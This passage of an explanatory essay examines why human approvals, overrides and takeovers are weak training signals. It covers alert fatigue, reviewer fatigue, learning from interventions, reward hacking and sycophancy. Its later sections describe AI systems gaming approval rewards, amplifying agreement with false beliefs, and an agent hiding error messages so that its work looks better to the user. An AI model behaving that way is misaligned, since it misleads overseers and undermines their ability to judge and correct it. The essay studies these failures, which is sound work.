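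Alerts with similar override rates can differ greatly in how often the overrides are appropriate. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, doctors overrode 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney overrides. By that standard, doctors wrongly dismissed about 6 per cent of all the allergy alerts and 69 per cent of all the kidney alerts. A system that learned only from acceptances and overrides would give both kinds of alert almost the same score. If it hid alerts with low scores, it would hide kidney warnings that doctors needed along with allergy alerts they were mostly right to override.

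Some overrides mean that the alert worked. Common reasons for overriding a drug interaction warning include "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended". In these cases, the doctor keeps the prescription but takes the recommended precaution. A log with only two categories, accepted and overridden, records the alert as a failure.

In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them. The rate was 98.5 per cent when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9 per cent when it was not, so an override gives almost no information about how serious the alert was.

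Many of the alerts were probably unnecessary, since 70 per cent concerned patients who had received the same drug before. But doctors may also dismiss alerts out of habit. Some told the researchers that they expect false alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default option. An override looks the same in the log either way. The patient's record of past doses is better evidence for removing an alert than the override is, though it doesn't guarantee that the next dose will be safe.

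Even the record of what the doctor did can be misleading. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, examined 382 alerts of types that doctors often overrode in an emergency department in Seoul. They judged only 7.3 per cent of the alerts clinically appropriate. The share was 7 per cent among alerts logged as overridden and 7.7 per cent among the rest, so the logged response gave almost no indication of whether an alert was appropriate.

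One reason was that doctors often cancelled an order after an alert and entered it again within 48 hours. When the researchers counted these cases as overrides, the responses became more informative. Only 15 of the 355 overridden alerts were appropriate (4 per cent), compared with 13 of the other 27 (48 per cent). The second group is small, and the reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were appropriate, but the comparison suggests that linking an alert to the doctor's later actions can provide information that a single click does not.

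### When rejecting takes more work

Accepting a recommendation usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean choosing a reason or working out a better answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some wrong. One group only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The other also had to type the right value for any figure they marked incorrect.

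Workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones but also more of the right ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' age, sex and other characteristics.

The overall accuracy does not show the shift toward accepting more figures, both wrong and right. The researchers scored seven figures per person, four wrong and three right. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement made people accept 5 percentage points more of the wrong figures and reject 11 points fewer of the right ones. Accuracy would rise by about two points. In a chemical plant, however, accepting a dangerous action can do far more harm than rejecting a useful one, so the same shift could make the plant less safe.

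This finding weakens *NPO*'s case for trusting engineers' feedback. The explanation logged with each override helps investigators, but having to write one may lead a busy engineer to accept a doubtful repair. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. A night-shift operator working alone can't divide the work this way, but the software could let the operator reject first and explain after the alarm has passed.

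In the same experiment, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three figures all right or all wrong. Attitudes mattered more, with workers who had a favourable view of AI accepting more wrong figures than sceptical workers did. The approval rate of a recommendation can therefore depend on who is on shift. Online workers checking ten figures have less training and less at stake than control-room operators, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a plant.

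### Random and systematic mistakes

If operators' mistakes are random, a system can still learn which recommendations are better. Suppose that careful operators would approve a recommendation with probability *p*, and that each recorded response is wrong with probability ε, whatever the case. The observed approval rate is then

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

As long as the error rate ε is below one half, a higher true rate *p* always gives a higher observed rate, so the ranking stays the same. With an error rate of 20 per cent, true rates of 90 and 60 per cent become observed rates of 74 and 56 per cent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, so the system needs roughly three times as much data to detect it as it would without errors. At an error rate of 45 per cent, the gap is only three points and detecting it takes about a hundred times as much data, and at 50 per cent the responses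 contain no information.

Real mistakes are seldom so even. In the Claude Code figures, people approve 86.4 per cent of unsafe commands but reject only 3 per cent of safe ones. If *s* is the share of cases in which a recommendation is safe, its approval rate is

0.864(1 − s) + 0.97s = 0.864 + 0.106s

The ranking stays the same, but the differences in approval rate become very small. A recommendation that is safe 99 per cent of the time has an approval rate of 96.9 per cent, and one that is safe 90 per cent of the time has a rate of 95.9 per cent. The second is ten times as likely to be unsafe, but the system would need about 6,000 responses to each to detect the difference reliably.

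Both calculations assume that operators are equally good at spotting every kind of mistake. When they aren't, the ranking can reverse. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 82 per cent of typing errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31 per cent of the mistakes they couldn't spot without understanding the reporting rules.

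Suppose that one version of an AI tool swaps digits in 10 per cent of its figures, while another breaks the reporting rules in 20 per cent. People accept 18 per cent of the first version's mistakes and 69 per cent of the second's. If they also accept 80 per cent of correct figures, their approval rates are

First version: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 74 per cent

Second version: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 78 per cent

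The second version makes twice as many mistakes but gets more approvals. With these catch rates, it would get more approvals whatever share of correct figures people accepted. Collecting more responses would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong ranking.

A control room could have the same problem. Operators can easily see that a recommended valve setting is outside the normal range, but they are less likely to notice a plausible setting that is wrong because of a slow chemical change that no gauge measures. If an adviser makes mistakes that operators tend to miss, the approval log will overstate how good its recommendations are.

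### Finding out what approvals are worth

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to document how far they can rely on an AI agent. Under this standard, a bank's claim about how independently its agent works fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". A high approval rate alone doesn't prove reflexive acceptance, since a very good agent would also get one, so the bank has to measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes.

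Planted test cases directly measure how often operators catch wrong recommendations. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software occasionally shows a recommendation that is known to be wrong, records the response and prevents the action from taking effect. The main drawback is that a company needs about 180 tests to measure a catch rate of about 14 per cent to within five percentage points. If a control room gets 144 alarms a day and one in a hundred is a test, that takes about four months, and the result is an average for all the operators who worked there.

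Tests also cover only the mistakes their designers thought of, and a high catch rate for obvious errors is weak evidence that operators catch subtle ones. In a plant, a false recommendation could distract an operator from a real fault, so it is safer to run most tests in a simulator. But operators who know they are in a simulator may pay closer attention than they do at work.

Independent experts can instead re-examine a sample of real approved recommendations, preferably without seeing the operator's answer. With the figures above, 1,000 approvals would include about nine unsafe recommendations, so random sampling finds few problems for a lot of work. Reviewers can find more by concentrating on actions that could do serious harm, but they need to correct for this choice when they estimate overall error rates.

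Reviewers may also miss the same things that operators miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, compared with 15 per cent of the commands that it blocked. Commands that were hard for the software to catch were apparently hard for people too, so combining the two checks helped less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent.

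Response times are easy to collect. An operator who approves a page of instructions in one second can't have read it, though an expert may recognise a familiar fault at a glance. A longer time doesn't show that the operator understood the page. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not, although slower workers did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Very short times are therefore useful for discarding approvals, but longer times are weak evidence for trusting them.

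A system can also estimate how reliable each operator is. Suppose two operators both reject 3 per cent of safe recommendations, but one catches 60 per cent of unsafe ones and the other 5 per cent. If 1 per cent of recommendations are unsafe, a rejection by the first operator raises the chance that the recommendation is unsafe to 17 per cent, while a rejection by the second raises it only to 1.7 per cent. A system can use estimates of these rates to give the first operator's response more weight.

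Reliability also changes with workload. Zhang and Rosewarne (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, developed a method that decides whether software or a human expert should handle each case. It models the expert's accuracy as changing with the number of cases already handled, using fatigue curves based on psychological research. In their experiments, it consistently outperformed the best existing methods, most of which treat an expert's accuracy as constant. A system that learns from approvals could give less weight to the hundredth response of a shift than to the fifth. It would need enough test cases to estimate that decline, and the estimates go out of date as operators change over months and years.

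A model can predict an operator's responses without measuring reliability. In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a hospital in Taiwan. Given one alert that the doctor had accepted and one that the doctor had rejected, the network scored the accepted one higher about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers propose hiding an alert or making it less intrusive when the network expects a rejection, and emailing doctors a weekly report of all alerts. The network's inputs include the doctor's identity, so a doctor who dismisses every alert would see fewer of them than a careful colleague with the same patient.

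Sending operators fewer requests can help by saving their attention for the cases that need it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who checks commands from a coding agent. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the reviewer received all 125 commands, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. That share fell to 42 per cent when software approved the commands it rated least risky and sent the reviewer the remaining 64 per cent. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the best number of requests for real reviewers is unknown.

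However, fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant, whose 18 actions included seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and allowed 40.3 per cent of the actions that went too far. Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

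The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, by about 20 percentage points. These participants chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8 per cent of the time. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Some of the seven unrequested actions were also fairly harmless. Even in the group asked to approve every action, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

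## What a correction or takeover tells the system

When the operator at the reactor changes a recommended valve setting from 55 to 70 per cent, the log records the rejection and the setting the operator chose instead. A takeover, in which a person takes control of a car or robot, provides a series of actions and shows when the person decided to step in. Software can learn from the actions, the timing or both, but each choice requires assumptions about how people behave. Most of the evidence comes from robots and driving simulators, where a single study can collect thousands of takeovers.

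### Copying the operator's action

The simplest way to learn from an expert, called behavioural cloning, is to record the expert at work and train a policy to imitate the recording. Small mistakes then carry the system into situations the expert never encountered, where it has no examples to follow and makes larger mistakes. In the worst case, doubling the length of a task quadruples the total error.

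DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", lets the partly trained system act and asks the expert what to do in the situations the system reaches. It then adds the answers to the training data and trains the policy again. With this method, the worst-case error grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But at each moment, a weighted random choice decides whether the expert's action or the system's takes effect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that a driver who turns the wheel may therefore find that the car responds late or not at all, and may then overcorrect, which spoils the data.

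In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the driver decides when to take over and keeps full control until the car is safe. Only these recovery actions enter the training data. On a simulated road with parked cars, the resulting policy had fewer collisions and left the road less often than policies trained with DAgger or behavioural cloning.

HG-DAgger relies on the expert taking an action worth copying, and taking it in time. Kelly and colleagues warn that it does not suit settings where people cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it. They also note that the expert sees things the system does not. If an operator opens the cooling valve because a colleague has phoned about a failing pump, the system learns to open the valve at whatever readings the gauges showed at the time.

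### Treating the takeover as a penalty

People often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations.

RLIF therefore uses the timing of the takeover and ignores the quality of the driver's action. The action just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning then carries the penalty back to earlier actions. If the penalty shrinks by a tenth with each step back, an action that reliably leads to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.35. The system can learn to avoid the actions that lead up to a danger as well as the danger itself.

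The method assumes that people are more likely to step in when the system acts badly. In simulations, it performed two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variants, and its advantage was greatest when the expert was poor. But the main simulated supervisors were programmed to step in about 95 per cent of the time when the system's action was clearly worse than a reference action, so these tests largely built in this assumption.

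RLIF also gives the highest possible reward, 0, to any action that doesn't prompt an intervention, so a dangerous action that nobody notices scores as well as a perfect one.

### Storing the takeover as experience

A system can also store the operator's actions alongside its own and evaluate both by their results. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a robot to insert industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. The operator could take control at any time by holding down a button. A small neural network, trained on 20 successful and 20 failed examples, detected whether the connector was in place from the camera image and sensor readings, and the system received a reward only when it was.

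Within three hours of practice, the robot inserted connectors reliably and faster than a skilled human demonstrator. It learned faster when corrections were short and specific. The researchers scripted the routine movements and capped its force at 5 newtons during contact, so the robot could make mistakes without breaking anything.

This approach can tolerate poor corrections, because an action that doesn't lead to success receives no lasting credit. But it needs a separate test of success. The connector robot's success can be checked within seconds, whereas the reactor's log never records *V(x,a)*, the true value of an action.

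| Method | Assumption about timing | Assumption about the operator's action | Meaning of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | People step in before it is too late | Good enough to copy | None; the software stores only recovery actions |
| RLIF | People step in more often when the system acts badly | May be poor | Consent |
| Stored experience | Any timing, though some timings teach more | May be poor if it sometimes leads to success | None; the result decides |

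### When people step in, and how well they act

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested these assumptions on eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 2,000 attempts. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and used its value estimates to judge the actions of both the robot and the person.

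In the steps before a takeover, the robot had usually stalled or lost progress, but its actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as at other times. People apparently took over because of a stretch of poor progress rather than a single bad action.

The researchers had asked participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which partly explains this finding. Stalled progress is also a weak predictor of intervention. A model based on it identified 61 per cent of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5 per cent of its predictions were correct, compared with 11.4 per cent for a model based on bad actions and 8.4 per cent for random guessing.

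When people corrected the robot, their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases, and about three in ten takeovers left the robot further from its goal. A reward model trained to prefer the person's action in every correction would therefore learn the wrong preference in roughly 30 to 48 per cent of cases.

Some of these corrections may have belonged to a different but workable plan, such as grasping an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. The participants also steered an arm with a 3D mouse, which is harder than typing a valve setting. Plant operators may well give better corrections, but designers would need to measure this before relying on it.

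An operator's experience affects both the timing and the quality of interventions. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could intervene once per recording by giving the robot a new destination. The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself.

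The robot did not explore statistically significantly more of the tunnels after a novice intervened than it did on its own. Experienced operators improved its performance overall, although in one tunnel the robot did better without human help. Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediate operators 4.2.

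A system that penalised every takeover would learn from the novices to avoid actions that the robot could have recovered from. Treating silence as approval would also be a mistake, because the experienced operators sometimes saw a problem and waited. Operators who disagree may also stay silent to avoid the extra work of correcting the system.

### A takeover that comes three seconds late

Suppose a car keeps to its lane for four seconds, then steers towards the verge. The driver is distracted, so three seconds pass before they take over by braking hard and swerving. At 72 kilometres an hour, the car has by then travelled 60 metres since its mistake.

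One way to learn from a takeover is to label a short window before it as bad and all other moments without a takeover as good. The table shows the labels for two possible windows.

| Second | What happens | Correct label | One-second window | Five-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Car keeps to its lane | Good | Good | Good |
| 3–4 | Car keeps to its lane | Good | Good | Bad |
| 5 | Car steers towards the verge | Bad | Good | Bad |
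| 6 | Car keeps drifting | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 7 | Car nears the verge | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 8–9 | Driver brakes and swerves | Late recovery | Copied | Copied |

The software labels the original mistake as good if the window is short, and labels two seconds of sound driving as bad if it is long. HG-DAgger would copy only the braking and swerving, so the car would learn to escape from the verge but not to avoid it. RLIF would assign some blame to second 5, but nearly as much to second 4. The software could distinguish the two seconds only after many drives in which keeping to the lane did not lead to a takeover.

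In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of such delays. They trained a simulated walking figure with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size. Its average reward was 4,165 when the simulated expert stepped in early, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

In one experiment with a simple driving simulator, some human supervisors failed to react in time, while others saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover. One method treated driving well away from any takeover as good. On a busy motorway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in every test, compared with 85 per cent of tests for HG-DAgger, which learns nothing from periods without a takeover. At a roundabout, the first method failed in 30 per cent of tests and HG-DAgger in 36 per cent, so periods without a takeover can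 still contain useful information.

The researchers' own method asks supervisors to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash they could no longer prevent. If a supervisor who was tolerating large errors still stepped in, the driving just before the takeover was probably worse than driving that a stricter supervisor left alone. The software applies the Bradley–Terry formula to many such comparisons to learn a penalty for each action. This reduced the failure rate on the motorway to 34 per cent, but the rate was 58 per cent with rougher ratings, so the method depends on supervisors judging their own delays fairly well.

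Taking over as early as possible can produce less useful training data. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated expert take over a drawer-opening task at fixed points and finish it, then trained the robot on the same number of expert actions for each takeover point. The robot succeeded in 42 per cent of tests when the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78 per cent when the expert had waited until step 80. The early takeovers filled the training data with movements the robot could already do.

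### Provoking takeovers and avoiding them

Another problem with turning takeovers into rewards or penalties is that the system can learn to change how often they happen. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated car from one driver's takeovers, with no reward for reaching its destination. At each takeover, the software raised the estimated value of the driver's action and lowered that of the car's rejected action. If the driver did nothing, it treated the car's action as acceptable.

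The full method also included a penalty for causing takeovers. When the researchers removed it, the car tended to drive straight towards the edge of the road, where the driver would take over. The high values assigned to the driver's actions had spread back to the actions that led to a takeover. The car reached its destination in only 2 per cent of tests.

When the researchers instead used a fixed penalty for each takeover, the car stayed parked at the start, where it couldn't make a driving mistake, and again succeeded in only 2 per cent of tests. RLIF's reward has the same weakness if supervisors object only to dangerous actions, because doing nothing then earns the maximum reward of 0. Doing nothing would earn less if supervisors also stepped in when progress stalled, as the people in the robot-arm study did.

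Huang and colleagues' full method reached the destination in 85 per cent of tests. Its penalty depends on how much the car's action differs from the driver's:

penalty = 1 − cos(angle between the two actions)

Here each action is an arrow whose direction depends on the mix of steering and acceleration. The penalty is 0 if the driver's and the car's arrows point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. A needless takeover therefore gets a small penalty, since the driver will probably do much the same as the car. But the penalty doesn't depend on the arrows' length, so when the wheel is straight, gentle braking and emergency braking count as the same action.

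The researchers trained each altered version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the fall from 85 to 2 per cent is very large, and they cite earlier studies that found the same two kinds of failure. A plant adviser could fail in similar ways. If it were rewarded for corrections, it could learn to recommend settings that operators were bound to change. If it were penalised for them, it could learn to recommend only what nobody would question. The same problem arises whenever a system learns to maximise people's responses.

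### Keeping a reward for corrections from spreading

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their data, gives a small bonus to actions taken during a takeover. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what the person was trying to do, without assuming the person's actions were the best ones. It is hard to keep the bonus from also rewarding the failures that caused the takeover.

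Reinforcement learning normally estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q = task reward + bonus + γ × next Q

Because the next *Q*, which is multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1, contains its own bonuses, they spread back step by step to the actions before the takeover. In the simulations, γ was 0.99 and the bonus was 0.025 per step. If a person kept control indefinitely, the bonuses would add up to 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5, while completing the task is worth 1. Getting stuck and waiting for help could therefore score higher than finishing.

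Q-OIL prevents this with two separate estimates:

Q_task = task reward + γ × next Q_task

Q_optimistic = task reward + bonus + γ × next Q_task

The robot mainly learns to choose actions with a high Q_optimistic. The bonus raises the value of an action during a takeover, but it never enters Q_task, so it can't pass back to earlier actions. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence on training. The bonus can still affect other actions, because a neural network that raises the value of one action may also raise the values of similar ones.

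In a simple grid navigation test, a system with one estimate got stuck, while the version with two estimates reached its goal. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but the version with one estimate got worse as the bonus grew.

The researchers then asked four people to supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rate. HG-DAgger learned something but copied too many poor corrections. RLIF and a stored-experience method similar to the one used by Stranghöner and colleagues failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. Both might have succeeded with more practice, but that would take more of the supervisor's time.

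On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 per cent higher than the alternatives', with almost 30 per cent less human effort. In the first of two tasks that needed two arms, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning never succeeded. In the second, pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the other method 30 per cent, but each had only ten attempts.

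Like the connector robot, Q-OIL relies on a reward for completing the task, which corrects the system when a person's action turns out badly. An adviser that learned only from an approval log would have no task reward to correct it.

### Adapting to ordinary drivers

Corrections are more reliable when the system is trying to learn what a person likes. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, most of whom work for the carmaker Porsche, studied a system that controls a car's speed (*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, 2026). Drivers can override it with the pedals or change its target speed. The adaptive version remembers these corrections and adjusts the speed the next time the car reaches the same place.

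Drivers tend to react late and too strongly, so the software modifies their pedal corrections before learning from them. It first extends each correction backwards by half its length, up to three seconds' travel. If a driver presses the accelerator between the 100- and 140-metre marks, the adjustment starts at 80 metres. The software then averages the driver's speed with its own. If the system was doing 80 kilometres an hour and the driver preferred 90, it aims for about 85 on the next drive. If the driver then chose 90 again, the target would rise to about 87.5.

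The researchers tested both versions in a simulator with 43 regular users of driver assistance. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 out of 5 with the ordinary version to 4.27 with the adaptive one, and the share of driving time with a correction active fell from 54.68 to 22.97 per cent. That share fell partly because the researchers didn't count a changed target speed as a correction if the adaptive version had stored it. But time spent overriding the system with the pedals also fell, from 22.32 to 12.04 per cent.

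Everyone drove the ordinary version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The system also learned from accidental corrections, which drivers found difficult and irritating to undo. The researchers suggest that the system learn only from corrections a driver makes consistently over several drives.

The study measured satisfaction rather than safety, and the two can conflict. The ordinary version always kept to the speed limit, but the adaptive one could exceed it if the driver had done so before.

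## What happens when approval is the reward

The adaptive speed controller moved only gradually towards what its drivers liked. A system trained to maximise approval goes further and searches for whatever operators will accept. Approval is then a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the outcome that matters. Operators approve some recommendations because they are good, and others because they save work, look familiar or match what the operator already believes. The more thoroughly the system searches, the more likely it is to find recommendations that please operators without helping them.

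### Why optimisation enlarges a small flaw

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward misspecification as any case in which the proxy reward ranks options differently from the true objective. Reward hacking occurs when training exploits that difference, raising the proxy reward at the expense of the true objective. The proxy reward and the true objective usually improve together early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the system towards unusual outputs that its evaluators have rarely judged, where superficial features can dominate the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target.

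The approval score of a recommendation can be written as

approval score = V(x,a) + b(x,a)

where *V(x,a)* is the true value of action *a* in situation *x*, and *b(x,a)* is everything else that makes the operator like it. Suppose that the adviser at the solvent reactor drafts three kinds of recommendation:

| Recommendation | Share of drafts | True value *V* | Pleasing term *b* | Approval score |
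|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve a little | 90% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cut the feed and check the pump | 9% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Reset the alarm and carry on | 1% | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The adviser writes *n* drafts and shows the operator the one with the highest approval score. The averages are:

| Drafts *n* | Approval score | True value | Pleasing term | Chance of "reset and carry on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
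| 1 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 5 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 20 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 100 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 63% |
| 300 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 95% |

When the adviser writes only a few drafts, the bad recommendation is seldom among them, so more drafts mostly help it find the careful one. The true value peaks at about 17 drafts. By 100 drafts, the true value is lower than if the adviser had picked a draft at random, but the approval score is still rising, so engineers who watched only that score would see steady progress.

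Most training adjusts a policy instead of choosing among *n* drafts, but the effect is similar. Lowering β, the weight on the penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one, acts much like raising *n*.

Optimisation doesn't always end this badly. If *V* and *b* vary independently, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point, choosing the best of 100 drafts raises the approval score by about 3.5 points, and half of that gain is a real improvement in *V*. The danger is greatest when the highest scores come mainly from *b*, as they do in the table.

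### When training increases agreement with false beliefs

Agreement is the best-studied way a model can please the people who rate it. A chatbot is sycophantic if it endorses what a user believes even when the belief is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the conditions under which training on human preferences makes sycophancy more common.

Ideal training under the KL penalty gives each answer a weight of exp(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward. Suppose that a user states a false belief and the old model agrees with probability *p*. Training changes that probability by

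p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

where m_agree is the average weight of the answers that agree, m_correct is the average weight of those that correct the user, and *Z* is the average over all answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average weight. If the old model agrees 10 per cent of the time and agreeing always earns one point more than correcting, the rate rises to 23 per cent when β is 1 and to 86 per cent when β is 0.25. If the old model almost never agrees with the false belief, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

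When optimisation is weak, only the average rewards matter, but strong optimisation gives more influence to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose that every correction earns 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 4. Agreeing answers then earn less on average (0.4 points). Weak optimisation (β = 10) slightly lowers the agreement rate, from 10 to 9.5 per cent, but stronger optimisation (β = 1) raises it to 21 per cent. A trial with weak optimisation can therefore be misleading about what the same reward will do under stronger optimisation.

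A reward model gets this tilt from the people who compare answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the tilt depends on the average log-odds with which people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. A simple majority for agreement isn't enough, because a few cases in which nearly everyone rejects a false answer can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if people choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

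To test how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

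Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its old rate is β × ln(m_agree/m_correct), or zero if that is negative, and it otherwise changes the result of training as little as possible. They proved this mathematically but did not train a model with the penalty. They do cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs software that reliably detects agreement, and training may exploit that software's mistakes too. It also needs to know which beliefs are false. Engineers can check a quiz answer, but if they already knew which of the operators' beliefs about the reactor were false, they could correct the operators directly.

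The researchers suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because people tend to reward answers that share their misconceptions. They have not tested this, but an approval log is similar, because the operator who faces the problem also rates the advice.

Human ratings don't always favour agreement, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human choices between chatbot answers. It took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 among visitors to a public chatbot-ranking site and 1.5 among annotators recruited in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that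 deserved it. For false claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points on the ranking site and −2.3 points in the five-country group. Higher stakes strengthened the preference for agreement on the ranking site but weakened it among the crowdworkers.

A plant can't assume that its operators resemble any of these groups. It would have to compare how they respond to advice that confirms a mistaken view with how they respond to advice that contradicts it. This is worth doing early, because a bias can sustain itself once training begins. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a system that can't distinguish approval from accuracy may become permanently agreeable, because its agreeable answers produce data that seem to justify them.

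### When operators see only part of what happened

Operators can also approve bad work because they can't see what was wrong with it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an evaluator who sees only some of what a system did and guesses the rest when rating it. Standard reward learning treats these ratings as if the evaluator had seen everything, so even with unlimited data it learns how good each run looks to the evaluator rather than how good it was.

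The researchers define two failures, both relative to the truly best policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the system looks better and evaluators overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the system does worse work, but evaluators underestimate it less. The researchers prove that if the best-looking policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy isn't the best-looking, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, but it doesn't assume that the system intends to deceive.

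In one of their examples, an AI agent installs graphics software on a user's computer, and the user sees only a log. The agent can try the installation normally, try it with a command that hides error messages, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention the software, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a success is worth 5 points, a reported failure −3, a hidden failure −5 and skipping 0. Suppose also that the user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a log with no mention of the software hides a failure, and so values such a log at −0.5.

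| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.25 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 |

Training on this user's ratings would teach the agent to hide errors unless the user believed that more than 60 per cent of silent logs concealed a failure.

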